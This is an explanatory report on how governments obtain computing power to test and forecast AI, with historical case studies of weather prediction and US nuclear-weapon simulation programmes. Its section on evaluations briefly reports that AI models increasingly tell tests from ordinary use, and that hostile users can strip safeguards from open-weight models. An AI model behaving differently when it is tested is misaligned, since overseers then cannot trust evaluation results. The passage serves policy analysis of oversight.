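# Government access to computing power for forecasting and regulating AI

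## What compute is and why a government would need it

Compute is the usual word in AI for computing power. It covers both the chips and the calculations they perform to train an AI model, run one, or simulate something like the atmosphere. Governments have bought computing power for about as long as electronic computers have existed, mostly for science and defence. More recently, some have wanted it to find out what commercial AI systems can do, check what companies report about them, and estimate what the next ones will be able to do. Companies own most of the machines suited to that work and nearly all of the most capable models.

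### Chips, FLOP and GPU hours

Most AI calculation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images and which are good at doing many simple calculations at once. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine.

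Computing power is commonly measured against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that can perform about 10^15 (a thousand trillion) FLOP per second at the precision usual in training. The biggest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The legal blog Inside Privacy takes this figure from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

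Public programmes usually hand out computing time in GPU hours, one GPU hour being one chip for one hour. Take the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the American programme that gives researchers access to AI compute. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, put its capacity at the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

5,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 43.8 million GPU hours a year

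The 43.8 million hours is a maximum, because chips stand idle between jobs and during repairs. The share of available hours that goes to useful work is called utilisation. At 80% utilisation, researchers would get about 35 million hours.

Chips in training reach perhaps 40% of their rated speed, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes. At that rate, a large training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours of H100 time. All of NAIRR's capacity would need more than a year and a half, even if its chips could work as one machine. They can't, because they are scattered over many sites. Colossus, the 200,000-chip machine that Elon Musk's company xAI had running in March 2025, would need about two weeks.

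### Training and inference

Training is the computation that makes a model. Developers feed it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce its errors. The main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then fine-tune the result by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, which takes much less computation. Inference is the computation used to run the finished model each time someone asks it a question.

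For most of the past decade, AI models became more capable mainly because developers trained them with more compute. Lately, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of the gains have come from letting models work for longer when they are used, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. The same model can therefore do better or worse on a test depending on how much compute the tester uses to run it, known as inference compute. Companies' compute budgets reflect the change. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research, with training counted as research. In 2024, research took the larger share.

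### How compute became a subject of policy

If more compute makes more capable models, a government that wants some say over AI could get it through compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this case at length. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that people can copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects made by very few firms. A large cluster of chips draws enough electricity to be hard to hide, its owner can shut people out of it, and anyone with access can count the chips. A state could therefore use compute to see who is building what, steer resources toward work it favours, and enforce rules.

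When Sastry and colleagues wrote, governments were already restricting chip exports to rivals and subsidising researchers' access to compute. The risks they listed were threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and too much power in one place. They also conceded that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute, so a state that monitors only large computers would miss them. Developers have since become better at distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, and this weakens the link between large computers and capable models a little further.

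Most of this argument concerns compute that others control, but a group of AI governance specialists connected it with the public's own need for compute in evidence to Britain's *Future of compute review*. They wanted the government to monitor large-scale use, and they wanted more compute for academics, partly so that people outside the companies could scrutinise commercial research. Governments have since spent heavily on supplying compute. In *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker of state-backed AI projects from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, 59% of projects are infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers, and governments announced more of these in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

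### Modelling, forecasting and testing

A government might put compute to three quite different public uses, and a machine that suits one of them may be poor at another.

The oldest government use of compute is modelling the physical world. Weather services and weapons laboratories turn physical laws into equations and solve them step by step on very large computers. This work usually needs high-precision numbers of 64 binary digits (bits) each, whereas AI models can run on 16 or 8. Chip designers have exploited this difference, and AI chips have sped up much faster at low precision than at high. Pilz and colleagues compare Fugaku, a Japanese public supercomputer, with Microsoft's Eagle. The two perform similarly on the standard high-precision test, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit precision because Fugaku has no GPUs. A country can therefore own a world-class scientific computer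 and still be poorly equipped to run AI models.

Forecasting AI progress can take little computing power. Much of the work is counting chips, identifying who has them and tracking how fast the numbers grow. Pilz and colleagues built their dataset largely from web searches and company announcements. They extrapolated from it to a leading machine in 2030 with two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of nine gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Forecasters need compute of their own when they want to estimate what AI models will be able to do with those chips. They have to test many models, each at several compute allowances, to draw a capability curve, which plots performance against the compute a model was allowed to use.

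Evaluations are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Governments have reasons not to leave them entirely to developers, who have incentives to withhold important information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use, and notes that models now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use. A tester who suspects that a model has recognized a test will want to repeat it under different conditions, and each repetition uses more inference compute.

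### Which tests need a government's own hardware

For many tests, a government needs no chips of its own. Companies keep the weights of most frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time) on their own servers and sell access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive its answer. The model runs on chips belonging to the company or its cloud provider, so an agency testing whether the model can find flaws in software needs only an account, a budget, and people who can write good tasks.

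Testing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, requires public hardware for some purposes but not others. Epoch AI points out that the big cloud companies host these models and sell access to them, as they do for other models. If the agency only wants to ask questions and mark the answers, it can buy that access. But a hosted service makes it harder to learn what a hostile user could do with a downloaded copy. Such a user can strip out the safeguards and run the model unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall it. To reproduce those conditions, the agency needs the weights on a machine it controls.

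Agencies also need computing power inside secure facilities to test AI models with classified information. For example, the best questions for testing whether a model would help someone design a nuclear weapon may be classified, as may the correct answers, and sending them to a company's server would disclose them to the company. An agency can set up an open-weight model in a secure facility by itself, but for a closed model, the company has to hand over a copy or build a protected installation.

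Some tests require retraining the model, for instance to see how it behaves once further training has removed its tendency to refuse requests. This need not take much compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by stronger ones. Permission to alter the weights is harder to get than the compute, and for a closed model only the developer can give it.

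None of these jobs requires a machine like Colossus. Training a frontier model from scratch would, but a government can test a model without being able to build one. "Own hardware" can include a rented machine, as long as the government decides what runs on it and the machine's owner cannot read the data.

### Four routes to compute

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses "public compute" loosely for government-funded schemes that give particular groups access to computing resources through hardware, vouchers for private cloud services, or time on public supercomputers. In this report, the term means computing capacity that a state funds and allocates, on machines it owns or rents. A government can also get computing done on machines it doesn't pay for, giving it four ways to obtain compute in all.

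A government can own supercomputers. The European Union's EuroHPC programme has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and runs a network of them, including LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. Researchers can apply to use them free of charge.

A government can rent compute from cloud companies, by the hour or on long contracts. Even major AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all of their compute this way.

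The third option is to accept donations. Nagar and Eaves report that the NAIRR pilot brought in 26 corporate and nonprofit partners. Firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia give cloud credits and other resources, which the programme pools with time on federal supercomputers, so it combines donated resources with government-owned ones.

A government can also require access, by law or under an agreement with the company. Testers then use the company's model and usually its chips. A duty to report is a weaker requirement. Sastry and colleagues discuss making cloud providers and developers disclose how much compute they use for training, which would give a regulator information but would not let it run tests.

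### Who owns the machines

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was the US government's Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which had 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, with more than 50 times Summit's performance.

Pilz and colleagues traced the change in ownership across some 500 machines. Companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest had mixed ownership. The dataset captures only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and it probably overstates the public share, because governments publicise their machines and companies often don't. The performance of leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 each year, and that of leading public machines by a factor of 1.9. If those rates hold, the ratio between the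 best of each will double about every two years.

Newer figures from Epoch AI divide ownership differently. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of the other 29%, Chinese companies hold a little over 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and much of the rest belongs to smaller cloud firms and to businesses that buy their own chips. The 29% also includes the US national laboratories, but Epoch AI has no complete breakdown. The "sovereign AI" projects that other governments support made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but they too seem to belong mostly to companies. The public share that Pilz and colleagues found in early 2025 is therefore still the best estimate available, though it is probably too high by now.

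The table compares some public and private holdings in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Researchers convert to this unit in slightly different ways, so only the rough proportions matter.

| Holding | H100-equivalents | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot (public programme, partly donated) | about 5,000 | August 2025 | Nagar and Eaves |
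| El Capitan (largest known public AI supercomputer) | about 44,000 | March 2025 | calculated from Pilz and colleagues |
| Colossus (xAI) | 200,000 | March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| OpenAI, all compute it uses | about 1.7 million | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Google, all compute it owns | about 5 million | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost about $600 million, while the hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. Since Colossus opened, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count. In November 2026 the largest was Colossus's successor, Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists under SpaceX. Location is also a problem for most governments, because 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch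 AI's *AI chips*.

No public programme spends nearly as much as the large AI companies. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that the five big American companies raised their combined capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, with over $800 billion projected for 2026. Anthropic, which is not one of the five, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), which is more than EuroHPC's seven-year budget.

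## Weather forecasting: a public service built on computing

Weather services have run large computers since the 1950s and have checked their forecasts against the weather throughout. Their record is therefore unusually good evidence of what a government gets when it pays for computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites estimates that forecasts from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) are worth about $31.5 billion a year and that 96% of Americans rely on them, often through television channels and phone apps that repackage them.

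### The ENIAC forecasts

By the early twentieth century, a few scientists had proposed forecasting the weather by calculation. Air obeys the laws of physics, so someone who knew its present state could in principle work out how it would change. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand and published the result in 1922. His forecast was wildly wrong, and the method needed far more arithmetic than people could do in time to be useful.

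In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann and his colleagues at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton won US Navy money for a project on weather forecasting by computer. Von Neumann later persuaded the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead it. The institute was building its own computer, but construction ran late, so the US Weather Bureau asked the Army to lend the group ENIAC, a 30-ton machine with 18,000 valves at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories in Maryland. The group ran the first computer weather forecasts on ENIAC.

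Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950), in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, simplified the problem drastically. They treated the atmosphere as a single layer of fluid and followed only its spin, using this equation:

d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

The first term, ζ (zeta), is the relative vorticity, which measures how fast the air spins around a vertical axis, as seen from the ground. Anticlockwise spin is positive. The second term, f, is the spin the air has from the Earth's rotation, which is zero at the equator and largest at the North Pole. The symbol d/dt means the rate of change over time, following the same parcel of air. Setting it to zero means that the parcel's total spin stays the same wherever it goes. When air in the northern hemisphere drifts north, f increases, so ζ has to fall by the same amount. The air starts to curve clockwise, which eventually turns it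 south again. This creates large waves in the westerly winds, and these waves steer much of the weather in North America and Europe.

A computer works with fixed places, so it needs the same equation in another form:

∂ζ/∂t = −v · ∇(ζ + f)

The left side is the rate at which spin changes at one fixed point. On the right, v is the wind and ∇(ζ + f) measures how steeply total spin varies from place to place. If the wind blows from a region with more total spin, the spin at the point increases.

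The group produced each forecast as follows:

1. They laid a grid of 19 by 16 points, 304 in all, over a region including North America, the North Atlantic and western Europe. Neighbouring points were 736 km apart at the North Pole and 494 km apart at 20 degrees north. ENIAC's memory was too small for a finer grid over the same area.
2. For each point, they read a number off the Weather Bureau's hand-drawn charts: the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, about half its value at sea level. At that level, some five kilometres up, the wind blows roughly along lines of equal height, so the heights determine both the wind and its spin.
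3. ENIAC calculated how fast the spin was changing at each point, using the values at neighbouring points.
4. It then converted those changes in spin into changes in height. This was laborious, because the change in height at any one point depends on the changes in spin across the whole grid.
5. It moved all the heights forward by one time step and went back to the third stage. With steps of one hour, a one-day forecast took 24 rounds. The group later found that three-hour steps, and so only eight rounds, gave practically the same answer.

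*The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) describes how five meteorologists arrived in March 1950 and worked for 33 days and nights to make four forecasts on ENIAC, all for days in early 1949 whose weather they already knew. The computer could hold only about ten numbers in its internal memory, so the team had to punch intermediate results onto cards, sort them and feed them back in, with 14 card operations for every time step. They used about 100,000 cards, and a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. The institute's own machine took five minutes two years later, and the laptop on which Lynch repeated the calculation took about 30 milliseconds.

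Lynch also scored the forecasts, which the original team had judged only by eye. He reran all four using a modern reconstruction of the 1949 weather and compared them with "persistence", the assumption that tomorrow's chart will look the same as today's. Lower scores are better in both pairs of columns. The gradient score measures errors in the slope of the pressure surface, which matters more to a forecaster because it drives the wind.

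| Starting date (1949) | Height error, forecast | Height error, persistence | Gradient score, forecast | Gradient score, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 113 m | 95 m | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January | 99 m | 115 m | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January | 93 m | 89 m | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February | 82 m | 81 m | 39 | 50 |

Persistence had the smaller height error in three of the four cases, twice by very little. The computer predicted gradients clearly better in three cases and about equally well in the other. This is a modest result, but meteorologists had expected worse from such a crude equation. Charney and colleagues called their 5 January forecast "uniformly poor" and mostly blamed the grid, whose points were too far apart to capture the storm over the United States. They traced other errors to the single-layer model, which cannot represent storms that draw energy from contrasts in temperature.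 They also had almost no observations over the Atlantic. A bigger computer would allow a finer grid and a fuller model, but it wouldn't supply the missing observations.

### Why finer forecasts cost so much

Suppose that a weather service halves the distance between its grid points. It now has twice as many points from east to west and twice as many from north to south, so each time step takes four times as much work. It also needs more steps. In the simplest methods, nothing in the model may travel much more than one grid interval in a single step, or small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. If Δx is the spacing, c the speed of the fastest wave and Δt the time step, the limit is roughly:

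Δt ≤ Δx / c

Halving Δx therefore halves the longest permitted step and doubles the number of steps:

2 (east–west) × 2 (north–south) × 2 (time steps) = 8 times the work

If the service doubles the number of vertical layers as well, the work rises 16 times.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which Thompson and colleagues call the world leader in forecasting models, reduced its grid spacing from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. That made the grid 23 times finer and multiplied the computing work by about 12,000 (23 cubed), before counting any extra layers. Forecasters also stopped relying on single runs, because tiny errors in the starting data grow into large ones. They now run an ensemble, repeating the same forecast many times from slightly different starting points to see how far the outcomes spread. An ensemble of 50 takes 50 times the work of one run at the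 same resolution.

Better mathematics can reduce the computing a forecast needs. Charney's group chose their simple equation partly because it leaves out gravity waves, fast ripples that travel at about 300 metres per second. Including them would have required steps of 15 minutes or less, or at least 96 rounds of calculation for a one-day forecast. Modern models include these waves. At a grid spacing of 16 km, a gravity wave crosses one grid interval in under a minute, yet *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that ECMWF's main model took ten-minute steps in 2015. This was possible because mathematicians had found methods that stay stable over much longer steps.

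In 2015, a ten-day ECMWF forecast covered two million columns of air in 1,440 steps, or almost three billion column calculations. The ensemble brought the total to about 40 billion, which ECMWF had to finish in two and a half hours, twice a day. Bauer and colleagues expected the next generation of models, with a spacing of about one kilometre, to need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation and about ten times as much electrical power. They thought a centre like ECMWF could afford perhaps 20 megawatts, so they considered new kinds of chip and rewritten software essential.

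### From a borrowed machine to permanent institutions

Governments took computer forecasting from experiment to routine use within about five years. A group in Stockholm made the first real-time computer forecasts in 1954. That year the United States set up the Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit, which the Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy shared. Faster computers alone did not make models with better physics usable. Multi-layer models did badly at first in daily use, so forecasters returned to the single-layer equation and used it for almost a decade.

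European states pooled their resources further when they founded ECMWF in 1975 to forecast weather four to ten days ahead. At that range, Europe's weather depends on conditions across much of the globe, so each country working alone would have needed a global model and a computer big enough to run it. Sharing a centre let them pay for one large computer and concentrate specialist staff around it. *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, a history from the UN's weather agency, WMO, describes skill at ten days as "little more than a dream" when the centre opened and reports that forecasters reached it in February 2010.

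ECMWF also keeps the world's largest archive of numerical weather prediction data, according to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020). It still has its own supercomputers in Bologna and uses cloud services alongside them. *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* (Snell, 2026) presents the two as complementary ways to meet aims that include reliable forecasts. A late forecast is of little use, so an agency with a two-and-a-half-hour deadline twice a day has good reason to want a machine that runs its own jobs first.

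### How much of the improvement came from compute

Forecasts three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of useful range per decade. According to Bauer and colleagues, a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They measure skill as the correlation between forecast and observed departures from the seasonal normal height of the 500-millibar surface. A correlation above 60% counts as useful, and one above 80% as highly accurate. Weather services worldwide run this check every day, but people who forecast progress in AI cannot check their forecasts this way.

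Computing power at the forecasting centres grew about tenfold every five years from the 1980s. Given the gain in forecasting skill, each extra day of range has come with roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. But skill and computing power could easily have risen for separate reasons, and Thompson and colleagues tried to estimate how closely the two are connected.

A study compared NOAA's computing power with the average error in its temperature forecasts. The average error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a drop of about a third of a degree, and differences in compute accounted for 94% of the variation in error at three days and 73% at seven. Accuracy thus improved at a roughly steady rate while compute grew exponentially.

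The percentages probably overstate how much compute contributed. Any two things that move steadily in one direction for 45 years will correlate closely, and satellites, physical models and mathematical methods all improved over the same period. NOAA's computing power grew by about 50% a year, or about eight tenfold increases between 1972 and 2017. Taken literally, the estimate of a third of a degree per tenfold increase attributes about 2.7 of the 2.8 degrees of total improvement to compute, which leaves almost none for satellites.

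Thompson and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They count the algorithms needed to exploit more compute as part of compute's contribution, and they base their causal claim on experiments rather than on the correlation. NOAA can run a calculation for two hours instead of the usual one and see whether the forecast improves. If it does, the result helps justify a machine twice as fast. Such tests are good evidence that compute helps and a sensible way to decide on the next purchase, but they can't show how much of the improvement since 1972 came from compute.

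Comparing the hemispheres helps separate the causes of better forecasts. In the 1980s, forecasts were much worse for the southern hemisphere than for the northern, because the south is mostly ocean and has few weather stations. After 1999 the gap nearly closed. Forecasts for both hemispheres used the same models and computers, so computing power can't explain why the south caught up. Bauer and colleagues attribute the south's gains to satellite data and better data assimilation, which combines scattered observations with a recent forecast to estimate the present state of the whole atmosphere.

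Bauer and colleagues give another example from February 2014, when a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. Researchers traced the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. When they reran the forecast and kept that area close to its true state, about half of the error over Europe disappeared. But data assimilation also uses a lot of compute. ECMWF's version runs the forecast model about 100 times over a 12-hour window to find the best fit to the observations. Better data and bigger computers therefore depend on each other, and Bauer and colleagues concede that the credit is difficult to divide.

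### Why American forecasts fell behind

The United States invented computer forecasting and had plenty of computers, but by the 2010s its politicians were complaining about its forecasts. The complaints intensified after Hurricane Sandy struck New Jersey in October 2012. ECMWF's model predicted about eight days ahead that the storm would turn toward the coast, while the American global model at first predicted that it would head out to sea. In 2013 a congressional committee held hearings on "restoring U.S. leadership in weather forecasting". One storm is weak evidence of a model's general quality, but critics pointed to a lasting gap and disagreed about whether to blame compute, data assimilation or organisation.

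Some evidence supports blaming compute. Thompson and colleagues report that the American global model has a grid spacing of 13 km, compared with 9 km for ECMWF's. By the cube rule, the finer grid needs about three times as much computation. They also note that four large oil companies each had a more powerful supercomputer than the one NOAA used for national weather forecasts, so the country could have afforded a larger machine for its weather service.

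But a threefold difference is small in this field. Compute grows tenfold every five years, so a threefold difference amounts to about two and a half years of growth. If skill rises by a day per decade, that would add about six hours of forecast range. This calculation is rough, and grid spacings from 2016 and later don't show how the machines compared when Sandy struck. Still, it suggests that raw compute was not the main cause.

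The record on data assimilation is more telling. In 1997 ECMWF introduced 4D-Var, a powerful technique that fits the model to observations over a stretch of time instead of at a single moment. Bauer and colleagues list the services that followed: France in 2000, Britain in 2004, Japan and Canada in 2005, and the US Naval Research Laboratory in 2009. Their list does not include the American civilian weather service. The Navy's inclusion also lends some support to the organisational explanation, since the expertise existed in the United States but in a different agency from the one that forecast for the public. ECMWF, by contrast, could concentrate its people on one main task and one global model.

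The evidence is circumstantial, and the explanations overlap, because an agency short of computing power will be slower to adopt a method that runs its model 100 times before the forecast begins. But the lag looks more like a failure to turn science into daily practice than a shortage of computers.

### Forecasts learned from data

Since the early 2020s, researchers have found a way to make forecasts with much less computing. They train a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. To make a forecast, they give the network the current state of the atmosphere, then feed each prediction back in as the next starting point. ENIAC's forecasts were built step by step in the same way, but the network doesn't solve equations of motion, so the rule tying the time step to the grid spacing no longer applies. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, compared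 with 1,440 for ECMWF's physics model in 2015.

NOAA put a set of these models into daily service in December 2025. TechSpot reports that the basic one, AIGFS, uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the conventional global model for a 16-day forecast and finishes in about 40 minutes. That figure excludes the energy used to train the model. Training takes a lot of energy, but an agency trains each version only once, while it runs forecasts several times a day.

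NOAA's machine-learning ensemble has 31 members. In early results, its forecasts stayed useful 18 to 24 hours longer than the conventional ensemble's and used 9% of the computing power. Forecasts have historically gained a day of useful range per decade, so this equals eight to ten years of progress. NOAA compared the new system with its own older one, so the results don't show how it compares with Europe's.

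Physics-based models are still useful. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that a 62-member ensemble combining learned and physics-based forecasts consistently beat either kind alone in initial tests. The two kinds presumably make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. NOAA has also kept investing in frequently updated models detailed enough to represent thunderstorms. One of these, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, entered service in November 2026.

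ECMWF routinely runs a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics model. In late 2026 it was extending the approach to waves, sea ice, dust, pollution, and forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Snell (2026) describes the six-week forecasts as experimental in *AIFS-SUBS*. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that hurricane forecasters in the United States are also using AI more and more.

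Private companies did much to start this change. NOAA's models build on work by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which could compete with national weather services because a trained network takes so little computing power to run. But the training data came from the public sector. Learned models of this kind generally train on a reanalysis, a consistent record of the global atmosphere that a weather centre produces by running decades of old observations through one modern data assimilation system. ECMWF produced the standard one, ERA5, for the European Union, using a physics model, a supercomputer and observations that many governments had paid to collect. ECMWF is already producing its successor, ERA6, which will span more than 75 years, and expects to publish the first part, from 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

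A learned model also needs the current state of the weather as its starting point. Until now, that has come from a weather centre's data assimilation, so a forecast that takes little computing has still depended on a much larger calculation run by someone else. To avoid this dependence, ECMWF is testing a prototype, AI-DOP, that learns from observations alone, without a reanalysis, and starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of measurements. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the prototype can produce a forecast within minutes of new observations arriving, and could in principle update every half hour.

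If AI-DOP works well enough for daily use, forecasters might no longer need a supercomputer to work out the current state of the atmosphere, but they would still need the measurements. Thompson and colleagues count more than 10,000 surface weather stations, 1,000 upper-air stations, 7,000 ships, 3,000 aircraft and about 230 satellites in the world's observing system. AI-DOP uses some of these observations and gets them through the same ECMWF system that collects and processes observations for the physics model.

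## Nuclear weapons: simulation in place of test explosions

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 23 September 1992, so its weapons laboratories can't check their most important simulations against new explosions, the way a weather service can check a forecast within days. Yet every year the directors of three laboratories must tell the president whether the weapons in the arsenal are safe and would work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore assess the nuclear parts, and Sandia assesses the rest, such as firing systems and parachutes. To support these assessments, the government set out in the mid-1990s to simulate nuclear explosions in three dimensions, on computers that did not yet exist.

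### Certifying weapons without testing them

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests starting in 1945. Congress suspended testing in September 1992, at first for nine months, and the suspension has lasted since. The country signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate has never ratified it.

Weapons designers used computers throughout the testing era, and simple models were good enough. *Nuclear Weapons* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, gives three reasons: key parts were so symmetrical that a two-dimensional model represented them fairly well, tests resolved whatever the model left uncertain, and new weapons usually replaced old ones before age became a problem.

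After 1992 the weapons had to last much longer than their designers had planned. Plutonium slowly decays and leaves helium bubbles in the metal, which affect its strength. Factories had changed their methods, so many replacement parts would differ from the originals. The designs also left little room for error. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009), a history that Livermore commissioned, quotes a Los Alamos manager who called them "the Ferraris of the nuclear-weapons age".

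The Energy Department, which runs the laboratories, adopted an approach it called science-based stockpile stewardship. Each year, staff take some weapons apart and inspect them. They also run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and they use simulations to work out what the findings mean for a whole weapon. Vic Reis, the official behind the plan, also wanted to protect the laboratories from budget cuts after the Cold War. "The first thing I had to do was to save the Laboratories," he recalled in 2005.

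### Working back to 100 trillion operations per second

The simulation programme, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), began in 1995. Its software divides a weapon into up to billions of grid points, much as a weather model divides the atmosphere, and calculates in short time steps how neighbouring points exchange mass and energy. Conditions vary far more in a weapon than in the atmosphere, and the software may have to follow a piece of material from a solid at room temperature to a fluid at tens of millions of degrees.

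GAO describes how the department arrived at its target. Some two-dimensional calculations took up to 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer from the period when engineers designed some of the weapons. Adding a third dimension made the same calculation 1,000 times larger. The department wanted even its largest results within several days, and it concluded that it needed 100 trillion FLOP per second, or 100 teraflops. GAO puts this at 10,000 times the power of the computers on which engineers had originally designed the weapons. A rough calculation shows how the numbers fit together:

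500 hours × 1,000 (third dimension) = 500,000 hours on the old machine

500,000 hours ÷ 10,000 (faster computer) = 50 hours on the new one

But the department also estimated that treating the physics in more detail could make the calculation another 100,000 times larger, which would turn the 50 hours into more than 500 years. A 100-teraflop machine could therefore run the first three-dimensional simulations, but only with simplified physics. The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023) likewise describes the target as the threshold for beginning to move from two dimensions to three.

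Even to reach this starting point, Livermore needed a computer about 7,300 times as fast as its best machine, which ran at 13.7 billion FLOP per second, within ten years. Under Moore's law, the chip industry's rule of thumb that performance doubles every 18 to 24 months, speed would have increased by a factor of 30 to 100 in that time. The programme couldn't wait for the industry to catch up, and set a deadline of 2004, because it wanted people who had worked on real tests to judge the simulations before they retired.

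### The government as first buyer

Supercomputer companies could not meet this demand by themselves. The federal government, which had been their main customer, was cutting its spending, and several companies went bankrupt, merged or left the business. ASCI "could not simply issue a purchase order", Larzelere writes, because the machines did not exist. Its best hope was the cheap microprocessor used in personal computers, which was improving faster than the specialised processors in supercomputers. Thousands of these microprocessors linked together might be fast enough, though many experts doubted that anyone could program such a machine or keep it running.

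ASCI spread the risk across three manufacturers, each working on a different design with a different laboratory. Intel built ASCI Red for Sandia out of more than 9,000 off-the-shelf chips, for about $55 million. IBM built Blue Pacific for Livermore, at a price of $93 million according to Netlib's *U.S. Department of Energy's Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative*, and Silicon Graphics built Blue Mountain for Los Alamos. The Department of Energy describes the Intel contract as effectively a research partnership, in which Intel took considerable technical risk. ASCI Red reached 1.06 teraflops in 1996, nearly three times the previous record, which a Japanese machine had set earlier that year (Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*).

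From 1997 the PathForward programme also paid companies to develop components that they would not have developed on their own but might later sell to others. In 2000, when the fastest computer ran at about three teraflops, it was funding technology for machines of 30 teraflops or more. Some of the money went into Lustre, a file system that lets thousands of processors read and write the same files. It is now the most common file system at major computing centres. Cray based a successful line of supercomputers on Red Storm, the successor to ASCI Red. Sales like these spread the cost of development beyond the weapons programme.

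The programme reached 100 teraflops in 2005, a year after its deadline, with a machine called Purple. Roadrunner passed 1,000 teraflops in 2008 by pairing ordinary processors with accelerator chips that IBM had adapted from the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3. Most leading supercomputers now use some kind of accelerator, usually GPUs. The newest machine, El Capitan, came from a $600 million contract with Cray, now part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The Department of Energy's *DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* gave late 2022 as the expected delivery date. The laboratory dedicated the machine in January 2025, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). TOP500, which ranks the world's supercomputers, lists it at 1.809 million teraflops in its *Highlights* (2026).

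Weapons software runs far below these machines' rated speeds. *Requirements for ASCI* (Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2003) found that the software achieved between 0.5% and 15% of the theoretical peak, which was typical of scientific computing. The report came from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence. The speeds below mix theoretical peaks with test results, so small differences between them mean little.

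| Machine | Laboratory | Manufacturer | Year | Teraflops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | Intel | 1996 | 1 | Department of Energy |
| Blue Pacific | Livermore | IBM | 1998 | 3 | GAO |
| Blue Mountain | Los Alamos | Silicon Graphics | 1998 | 3 | GAO |
| ASCI White | Livermore | IBM | 2000 | 12 | Schwitters and colleagues |
| Purple | Livermore | IBM | 2005 | 100 | Larzelere |
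| BlueGene/L | Livermore | IBM | 2005 | 360 | Larzelere |
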